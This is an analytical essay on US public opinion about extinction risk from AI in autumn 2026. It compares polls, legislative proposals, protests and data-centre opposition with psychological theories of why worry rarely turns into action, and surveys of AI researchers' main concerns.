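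Within days, Trump moved from reassurance to attacking people who raised concerns about AI. On 13 September he accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed "very negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he posted that people who wanted limits on AI belonged to a "sick conspiracy". The Indian Express' *'A sick conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he compared their warnings to those about climate change, which he also rejects. He called himself a "Hoax Buster" and wrote that having him in charge was enough protection. The heads of several AI companies had by then called for a slower pace, and he asked why they would want rules that might hurt their own businesses.

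Other politicians took the opposite side. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) describes members of Congress and the European Union calling for limits in the same week as Coxon's post. European voters may have felt differently from officials in Brussels, and polls of Americans can't show whether they did.

Sanders and Casar unveiled their full bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial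 superintelligence* (2026).

Published descriptions of the bill differ on which AI it would ban. In the summary that MeriTalk cites, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, so it would include AI that only equalled people. In the sponsors' press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the ban covers AI that exceeds people in most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Someone could support the second ban and oppose the first, so pollsters asking about "banning superintelligence" would need to specify which one they meant.

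The White House chose a much lighter measure. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

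### What the polls found

Within a week of Coxon's post, pollsters were surveying the public. Politico commissioned the first of these polls from Public First (the London polling company, not the American political network of the same name), and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. CBS News and YouGov ran the next poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos followed with one reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac polled on AI again at the end of the month, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two more polls appeared in October, one from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and one from ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, which The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is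 bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Poll | Dates | US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | How great is the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
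| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Have AI companies done enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have not |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Not given | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
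| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | Not given | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% high |

Three of these polls asked directly about the end of humanity. The headline figures were about two-thirds in Politico's poll, 73% in Quinnipiac's and 33% in ABC's. Most of the difference comes from which answers each figure includes. Politico's includes people who saw a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac's includes people who were somewhat concerned. Counting only the strongest answers, 37% of Politico's sample called the risk significant or almost certain, 38% of Quinnipiac's were very concerned, and 33% of ABC's saw a high risk. These figures are close, though believing a risk is high isn't the same as being very worried about it. Between a third and two-fifths of Americans seem to have been seriously alarmed about extinction that autumn, and roughly as many again seem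 to have been uneasy.

Extinction was still not most people's greatest fear about AI. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. A law against misuse might satisfy many of the 52% while doing nothing about alignment.

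Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. When Politico offered two positions, 48% of respondents preferred to pause development because AI was already "good enough", while 31% wanted it to continue for its benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The two questions differ in other ways, but many supporters of a pause would probably have chosen a slowdown if Politico had offered one. CBS News also concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI, not stop it. Sanders can therefore claim wide support for the first step in his bill only if he leaves out the option of a slowdown.

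Even a simple question can get different answers depending on its format. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, with half unsure or not answering. A few weeks later, ABC's pollsters found 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good. Positive opinion is unlikely to have risen by 31 points in that time. Almost nobody was left undecided in the ABC poll, so many people who gave an opinion must have been people who would otherwise have said they weren't sure. These are people like Gwen, or people who had not made up their minds, and campaigners should not treat their answers as settled convictions.

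### Did the warnings change anyone's mind?

In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight. That is nearly three times the share who named AI in Otto's latest survey, but people can follow these reports without connecting AI with extinction.

Attitudes moved far less. In late September, after Coxon, Hubinger and the president had filled the news for more than two weeks, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. The pollsters described this as little changed from March. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. This was the highest figure since they began asking in March, but the poll's margin of error was three points.

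This is weaker evidence of public indifference than it may appear. People can reasonably believe both that a chatbot improves their working day and that its successors might kill them, in which case a warning about extinction gives them no reason to change their answer about daily life. In the ABC poll, for example, 57% thought AI was bad for society but only 49% thought it was bad for them personally. A fair test would have asked people Quinnipiac's question about human survival before and after 8 September. Quinnipiac's 2023 result can't serve as the earlier figure, because people were asked whether AI will threaten humanity or help it, not how concerned they were that it might threaten human survival. The rise from 54% to 73% may come entirely from the change of wording.

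About half of the Americans Politico polled thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Still, Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. Support for outside control was high, with 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

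So the accord of 29 September, under which the companies police themselves, differed from what most people wanted. This fits the argument that politicians can ignore a majority that doesn't press them, but it fits equally well with the president simply disagreeing with the majority. Congress had little chance to act either way, because the House was in recess until November.

Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but the gap was smaller than on many issues. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump's. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The second gap is wider, but the polls asked different questions and compared different groups, so it doesn't show that Trump's attacks had pushed his supporters away from the issue. Any such effect was limited, since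 about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast even after he had called the warnings a hoax.

### How many people don't care?

None of these polls measured indifference directly. The closest measure was the 25% of Quinnipiac's respondents who were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, about human survival. That group would include sceptics like Ruth, complacent people like Farida and accepting ones like Lars, so the share who simply don't care must be well below 25%.

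These figures may overstate how much the public cares. It is easy to tell a pollster over the telephone that you are somewhat concerned about the survival of humanity, and it would feel odd to say that you aren't. Some of the 35% who chose that answer may have given the matter no thought before or after the question. This explanation is less convincing for the 38% who said they were very concerned.

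People can also care a lot without expecting to be able to help. Theusch, the truck driver, mentioned the film *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He sounds much more like Piotr than like someone who doesn't care. Every poll in the table would have recorded that he was worried, but not that he felt unable to do anything about it.

### Data centres on election day

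By the midterms on 3 November, AI had become an election issue, mostly because of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) draws on exit polls of thousands of voters, interviewed at polling places and in the preceding weeks. More than half said AI data centres were a major factor. Compared with Puck's 1% in June, this looks like a very large rise in salience.

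Most of that rise probably comes from the difference between the questions. Puck's voters could pick only one issue, while the exit poll let voters call any number of issues a major factor. CBS News (2026) reports that roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living. When voters had to choose the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, though immigration was second among people voting Republican. Voters may also call an issue a major factor without changing their vote because of it. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

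Some voters may have acted on the issue. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers describe their August poll of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents still leaned towards the Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This could mean that data centres won votes for Democrats, or that people picked up the view from candidates they already liked, since many Democrats campaigned on it.

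The researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, and the answers are the best evidence of how much that opposition had to do with AI itself. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, noise and other effects on the quality of life in 15%, and higher utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, including one respondent who wanted AI "proven safe" before any large-scale deployment. In Puck's June poll, 53% of voters opposed a data centre for ordinary digital services in their own community, and 62% opposed one for AI. Here too, most of the opposition was to data centres of any kind, and AI added only nine points.

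CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters tended to oppose a local data centre. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. But harm to society can mean lost jobs or cheating in schools. The exit poll grouped all these harms together, so it doesn't show how many voters had extinction in mind.

It also can't show whether the alarm of September had faded by late November. General attitudes were about as negative in late September as they had been in the spring, so there was little increase to reverse. Attention is more likely to have dropped. The Talking Points Memo article, published after the election, explains the public's hostility to the industry through water, noise and electricity bills, but it uses answers collected in August, before Coxon resigned. To find out whether Coxon's warning stayed with people, someone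 would have to repeat Otto's open question and see how many still named AI without a prompt.

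## What stands between worrying about AI and acting on it?

Many Americans were seriously alarmed about extinction from AI in the autumn of 2026, but very few acted on it publicly. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 170 million views by 25 September, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). On 17 September, nine days after he published it, about two dozen people joined a march against OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026).

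Psychologists and sociologists have several explanations for why people worry about a problem but don't act on it. Most come from studies of other problems, such as climate change and tetanus, and few researchers have tested them on AI.

### Death, distance and scale

Thinking about extinction means thinking about one's own death. According to terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues apply to AI, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to their group's values. In one experiment, Rosenblatt and colleagues (1989) asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail for a hypothetical woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. *Many Labs 4* (2022) cast doubt on the theory when 17 laboratories repeated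 a related experiment with 1,550 people and found no effect.

Nobody seems to have tested whether fear of death makes people avoid the subject of AI risk. Extinction messages did worst in Trippenbach and colleagues' own message test, but a message can fail for many reasons. They also discuss the 1983 film *The Day After*, which doesn't fit the fear-of-death explanation because it depicted nuclear war and still influenced opinion and policy. They argue that viewers could relate to it because they knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, the problem with messages about extinction by AI is that the threat is unfamiliar, and fear of death may have little to do with it.

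Psychological distance is a broader version of the same idea. It is how remote something feels, whether because it is far away, far in the future, unlikely, or happening to other people. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people think about remote things abstractly and near things concretely. In a survey of 1,822 people in Britain, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) found that those who felt climate change was closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious effects in developing countries were also readier to act, so distance doesn't always discourage action.

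The September warnings were a crude test of this idea on AI. Coxon and Hubinger told an enormous audience that catastrophe could come within ten years. If remoteness in time had been the main obstacle, the crowd in San Francisco might have been bigger. But superintelligence can still feel remote in other ways, since nobody has encountered one.

People are also bad at responding to scale. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A common explanation is that people picture one oil-soaked bird and put a price on how it makes them feel.

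In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Some philosophers think going from 80% to 100% is far worse than going from none to 80%, because extinction also rules out all future generations. In the basic version of the question, only about a quarter of participants agreed. Yet most wanted to prevent extinction, and people do march about disasters much smaller than the loss of 80% of humanity. Insensitivity to scale might explain why people treat extinction as one more disaster, but it doesn't explain why they do less about it than about other disasters.

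### Is there a limit to worry?

Joe is two months behind on his rent and may have no worry to spare for AI. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) popularised the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear displaces an old one. She drew on research with Argentine farmers, whose worry about politics fell as their worry about the climate rose, although the political risks had not changed.

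The pandemic let researchers test this on a larger scale. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after Covid had arrived, and found that they were no less concerned about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) came close to testing the idea on AI in three experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, such as bias and misinformation. Joe can probably worry about both his rent and AI, but he lacks the time to write letters to members of parliament.

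### Expecting to make no difference

The bystander effect is the tendency to help less when other people could help instead. Darley and Latané (1968) had students in New York talk over an intercom and played them a recording that sounded like another participant having a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

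About eight billion people could leave the job of making AI go well to somebody else. This loosely resembles an extreme case of the bystander effect, though nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment. A student in the bystander experiments could get up and fetch help within a minute, but Farida, who leaves AI to the regulators, can't be sure that a letter from her would achieve anything.

Her doubt is an example of low efficacy, the belief that one's own actions will have little effect. The Indian Express likens people who hear about AI doom and carry on as before to a smoker who knows the harm but smokes anyway. But a smoker who quits gets most of the benefit himself, while one letter hardly changes the odds of AI going well, so low efficacy may be an accurate judgement rather than a bias. Some people also expect every letter to fail. At a 2024 protest in New York, most passers-by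 ignored the campaigners, and the most common objection was that AI doom was inevitable, according to a post quoted in ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024).

Others don't see AI as a political problem. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone like this can be worried enough to take an evening course without thinking of writing to a politician.

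A study of tetanus vaccination suggests that simple practical help can move people from worry to action. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave students at Yale a booklet about the disease. The more frightening version changed their attitudes but made little difference to how many got vaccinated. A map with the health centre marked on it and advice on fitting a visit into the day did help. Of the students who received these, 28% got the injection, compared with 3% of the others. ControlAI's ready-made letters to politicians work on the same principle.

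Fear without a plan might make matters worse. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over extinction forecasts can paralyse people, or make them willing to hand power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for promises of safety. Evidence from other fields is more reassuring. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers on frightening messages, covering more than 27,000 people. They found that the messages generally worked, especially when they told people they could do something, and found no circumstances in which they backfired. Most of these studies concerned things people can do for themselves, such as getting a health check, so Véliz could still be right about AI.

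Research on online privacy offers the closest match to Piotr, who worries about AI every night and thinks nothing can stop it. Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) surveyed 1,506 American adults, and 58% both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. The researchers called this resignation. Resigned people look indifferent because they keep handing over their data. Those who knew more about marketers' methods were more likely to be resigned. If the same is true of AI, teaching Gwen about it could leave her as resigned as Piotr.

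This theory is also borrowed. A pollster could test it by asking people whether they want a say in the building of superintelligence and whether they have accepted that they have none. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in their research saw AI as something that happens to them, which at least sounds like resignation.

### Guessing what other people would do

Some people may keep quiet about AI because they misjudge what others think. Climate researchers have studied this problem, called pluralistic ignorance, most thoroughly. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. 69% said yes, but respondents guessed on average that only 43% of people in their country would. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found an even larger gap in the United States, where 66%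 to 80% of people supported major climate policies but the average guess was between 37% and 43%.

Misperceptions like these matter if people give only when they think others will. In an American experiment by Andre and colleagues, people gave more to a climate charity after learning how many others were trying to fight climate change.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, though. When people don't know a percentage, their guesses tend to drift towards 50%. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average guesses were below 50%. Some people may also have told the pollster they would give 1% of their income when they wouldn't actually do it. If far fewer than 69% would, guesses of 43% may have been too high.

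There seems to be no equivalent study of AI. In a September Data for Progress poll, 68% of likely voters said they would support Sanders and Casar's bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Pollsters could test for pluralistic ignorance simply by also asking the same people how many others they think support it. Until they do, we don't know whether Americans underestimate one another's worry about AI. They may judge it fairly accurately, since newspapers widely reported the autumn's polls.

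Campaigners have acted as though people don't realize how many others share their worry. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe, is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build it. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A public list of names can create this, unlike a private poll.

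In Canada, the ControlAI campaigner Ishual has tried something similar with politicians. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), he reports briefing over 135 of the country's roughly 430 federal lawmakers since July 2025, each for at least half an hour. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement. He had earlier hoped to start a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they already hold once they see others do so. The number of supporters doesn't show that one happened, because some lawmakers may already have been worried and waiting for others to speak up, while others may have learnt about the risk in his briefing.

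### How one person can stop a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how a person's decision to act depends on how many others are already acting. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be acting before they join in. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits for fifty others.

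Imagine 100 people in a square who are all worried about AI. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two protesters, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well. This continues until all 100 are protesting.

Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The person with threshold 0 starts as before, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody joins. A passer-by would see one eccentric and ninety-nine people who seem not to care, even though the crowd is almost exactly as willing to act as before.

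| Thresholds of the 100 people | Average threshold | How many protest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 ... 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 ... 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 2, 3 ... 99 | 49.49 | 100 |
| One person at 0 and ninety-nine at 3 | 2.97 | 1 |

The last crowd is by far the most willing, but only one person protests. If two more people were willing to go first, everyone else would join. On this model, a small protest is poor evidence that few people would join a larger one. A campaign that finds a few people willing to go first may also achieve more than one that makes everybody slightly more concerned.

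The model is easier to illustrate than to apply. Nobody can observe a person's threshold in advance, and people can't see what everyone else in the country is doing. Anyone can also explain a protest afterwards as a cascade, or the lack of a protest by saying that someone with a low threshold was missing. To apply the model to AI, researchers would have to ask people how many others would need to be marching before they joined, and then see who turned up.

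### Marches, petitions and letters

Protests about AI safety have grown, but not steadily. A London march in February 2026 passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* called it Britain's biggest AI protest up to then and estimated that 300 people were there at its peak. Pull the Plug, one of its two organizers, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. The other organizer, PauseAI, protested in London again on 21 November. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) put that crowd at roughly 1,000, though Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds".

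In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race organised the July march described in Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* and the small one in September, which drew "dozens" according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). On 20 October a newer organisation, Irreplaceable, held walkouts across 50 American cities and campuses to demand a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Stop the AI Race returned to OpenAI on 14 November to ask for a treaty between the United States and China, as enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race* reported. The most recent London march took place on 5 December, according to Mills' *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

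| Date | Place | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London | About 20 | ReadWrite |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200 | Hindustan Times |
| Thursday 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| Tuesday 20 October 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
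| Saturday 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | enikos.gr |
| Saturday 21 November 2026 | London | Roughly 1,000 | ETV Bharat |
| Saturday 5 December 2026 | London | Hundreds | Mills |

The two smallest protests after Coxon's warning were on working days, so more people would probably have come at a weekend. Even so, 1,000 people is a tiny fraction of a city of about nine million. Katia Bravo, a student at the November protest in San Francisco, admitted that the movement might sound like a whisper, but thought that enough people whispering together would make a lot of noise. In Granovetter's model, a small protest can grow into a large one, but it can also stay small for years.

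Signing a statement or petition is easier than marching, and more people have done it. The Statement on Superintelligence has at least 71,390 signatures. YouTube creators with more than 300 million combined subscriptions have backed Team Human, a petition for international agreements to slow advanced AI. But Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that subscribing to a creator's channel doesn't mean someone has signed the petition, and many people subscribe to several channels.

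The same article reports that, by 6 October, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI deliberately. That must be a far larger share of the industry than 71,390 is of the public. This may be because employees know more about the subject, but also because they can see which of their colleagues have signed.

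Letters written soon after Coxon's post did less well. Two days after it, a woman named Courtney used Resistbot, a service for contacting American politicians, to start an open letter asking the Senate to ban superintelligence. Her letter, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, has 645 signatures. A second Resistbot letter from the same day, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, quotes Coxon's warning and has 233. By contrast, a petition against a single data centre in Landover, Maryland, drew more than 25,000, according to FXBG Advance's *AI Data Centers*. The woman who started it did so despite having just been evicted from her home.

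### Why a data centre fills the room

In February 2026, more than 300 people filled a room built for 80 in New Brunswick, New Jersey, to oppose a fairly small data centre. The council voted unanimously to stop it, less than two weeks after the plan became public. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that the number of groups opposing data centres rose from 396 to 833 between the end of 2025 and March 2026. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that the projects blocked or delayed in those three months were worth about as much as those in the whole of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that the total fell in the next quarter, but that there were 142 protests in one July weekend.

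A typical meeting about a data centre isn't much bigger than an AI safety march. The New Brunswick crowd was about the size of the London march in February, and News From The States' *Lowndes County residents demand transparency in hyperscale data center development* (2026) reports that 150 people came to a courthouse in rural Alabama. The difference is that these meetings happen in hundreds of places, many of them small. Tom's Guide's *A town of 6,600 people* describes a Facebook group in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, that opposed a $900 million data centre and power plant and reached about 700 members. If they all lived in the town, they made up more than a tenth of its population.

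The obvious explanation is that people act on threats near them. In WPTV's *We need answers*, residents of Martin County, Florida, object to a data centre half a mile from a primary school, citing noise, water, electricity bills and home values. They also admit that they don't know whether any of these harms will happen. So uncertainty about a harm doesn't by itself stop people from acting, at least when they can picture the harm and the school.

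But a local campaign also gives people much more influence. Hours before the deadline in Upper Sandusky, organisers were still 20 valid signatures short of putting a ban on the ballot. A resident who signed that day could see that her name mattered, and nearly 77% of voters later approved the ban. Nobody who signs a letter about superintelligence can see a comparable effect. Many residents were at first uncomfortable speaking in public because they feared trouble with their neighbours, but in a small town they could soon see which neighbours had joined, as Granovetter's model requires.

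The effects of proximity and influence are hard to separate, because a local council can usually refuse a nearby building. Two marches in London provide only weak evidence that having a decision people can influence matters more than the topic. Pull the Plug's march on 5 December seems to have drawn fewer people than PauseAI's march two weeks earlier, where several protesters talked about extinction. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug's invitation, lists only present harms, such as misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage. If present harms were enough to bring people out, Pull the Plug's march should have been the larger one, but the counts are rough and the organisers were different.

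The data centre campaigns are also not necessarily about AI. *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) describes them as cutting across party lines, and a co-founder of the group behind the July protests used to lead part of the conservative Tea Party movement. Only 14% of Americans would support an AI data centre in their community, according to The Straits Times' *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio asks whether the movement is a popular revolt or ordinary nimbyism, the wish to have data centres built somewhere else.

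Some activists have tried to join the two causes. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that speakers at the October walkouts in Colorado called for a freeze on AI and a halt to new data centres, and also raised jobs and the climate. This may bring in more people, though some will care only about how data centres affect the water supply.

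### Opinions that may not be beliefs

All these explanations assume that people who tell a pollster they fear extinction really fear it. Political scientists have long had reasons to doubt such answers. Philip Converse (1964) studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues their answers changed so haphazardly that he concluded many had no real opinion and were choosing more or less at random. When Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, about a third gave an opinion on it.

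If worry about AI is like this, there may be no barrier between worrying and acting, because most people aren't worried. They have a vague impression, partly from films, and say they are "somewhat concerned" when asked. This would explain why answers shift so much with the wording of a poll, and why so few of the millions who read Coxon's post marched. This explanation is also simpler than supposing that bystander effects, resignation and fear of death all hold people back.

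However, carrying on with ordinary life is not good evidence that someone doesn't believe in the risk. Someone who thought humanity had a more than 10% chance of dying out by the next World Cup would still have a nearly 90% chance of needing a pension, and would be wise to keep paying into it, although the Irish Times jokes that there would be little point. Staying away from a march doesn't prove much either, because one more marcher can achieve so little.

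Weak opinions are a more plausible explanation for some people than for others. They don't fit Piotr at all, and probably not the people who named AI unprompted in Otto's survey.

Campaigners should give practical directions to people who have a real fear about AI but don't know how to help. People with only a vague impression of the issue need to think it through first.

Pollsters could test whether people who say they are worried about AI hold a real belief by interviewing the same people again, as Converse did, instead of drawing a new sample each time. They could also pay each person a few dollars for taking part and let them give some of it to a group campaigning for or against AI regulation. If people who said they were very concerned gave the same answer six months later, and donated more than other respondents, it would be hard to argue that they had no real belief.

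## Why do most AI researchers put other worries first?

Some people who tell pollsters that they fear AI may hardly have thought about it, but AI researchers think about it for a living. Even so, very few of them mention human extinction when asked what worries them most. Indifference is unlikely to be the reason. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bao and colleagues that classed only 0.2% of AI scientists as indifferent to AI, compared with 3.1% of the public. The researchers might instead be complacent, like Farida, who has never checked whether anyone is dealing with the problem, or sceptical, like Ruth, who knows the arguments and rejects them.

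### One worry each

O'Donovan and four colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of the people invited. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are weaker evidence about staff at AI companies.

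One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, sometimes putting one answer into two or three. The table shows a selection.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
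| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety in general | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |
| AI progress slowing down | 1.0% |

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account by the team member who did most of the sorting, stresses that existential risk, which came sixteenth, missed the top ten. But a worry's rank depends on how finely the categories divide it. An answer about a superintelligence that escapes human control could have gone under existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment or general safety. Those five add up to 12%, more than malicious use alone, although some answers may count twice. The four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) cover nearly 25% of answers. So merging categories makes the fear of losing control look more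 common but doesn't make it the most common worry.

The researchers were also optimistic. Most (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

Of the researchers, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. UCL did not define the term. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which looks like the attitude safety campaigners complain about. Yet they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). Among those who rejected inevitability, 10% named hype. People who expect advanced AI seem to include both the most enthusiastic researchers and the most frightened, while many of the rest think the subject is overblown.

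### How 3% and 5% can both be right

Nine months earlier, in October 2023, a research group called AI Impacts had asked 2,778 published AI researchers for probabilities instead. For the main question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median for "extremely bad" was 5%, and that 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

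These results don't conflict, though they can produce opposite headlines. A journalist could report from UCL's survey that only 3% of AI researchers put extinction first, while newspapers reported from the AI Impacts survey that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 3% is a share of researchers, and the 5% is an estimated probability.

Suppose 100 researchers each think there is a 90% chance that AI will make fraud much worse and a 5% chance that it will kill everybody. If someone asks for their one main worry, all 100 might say fraud and none extinction, even though each would put the probability of extinction at 5%.

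In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. These respondents gave extinction a median probability of 5%, but they ranked nearer harms higher, much as UCL's respondents did.

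It is still odd to believe in a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about fraud. A 5% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than most other disasters people worry about. Insensitivity to scale may partly explain this, or the 5% may never have been a settled belief.

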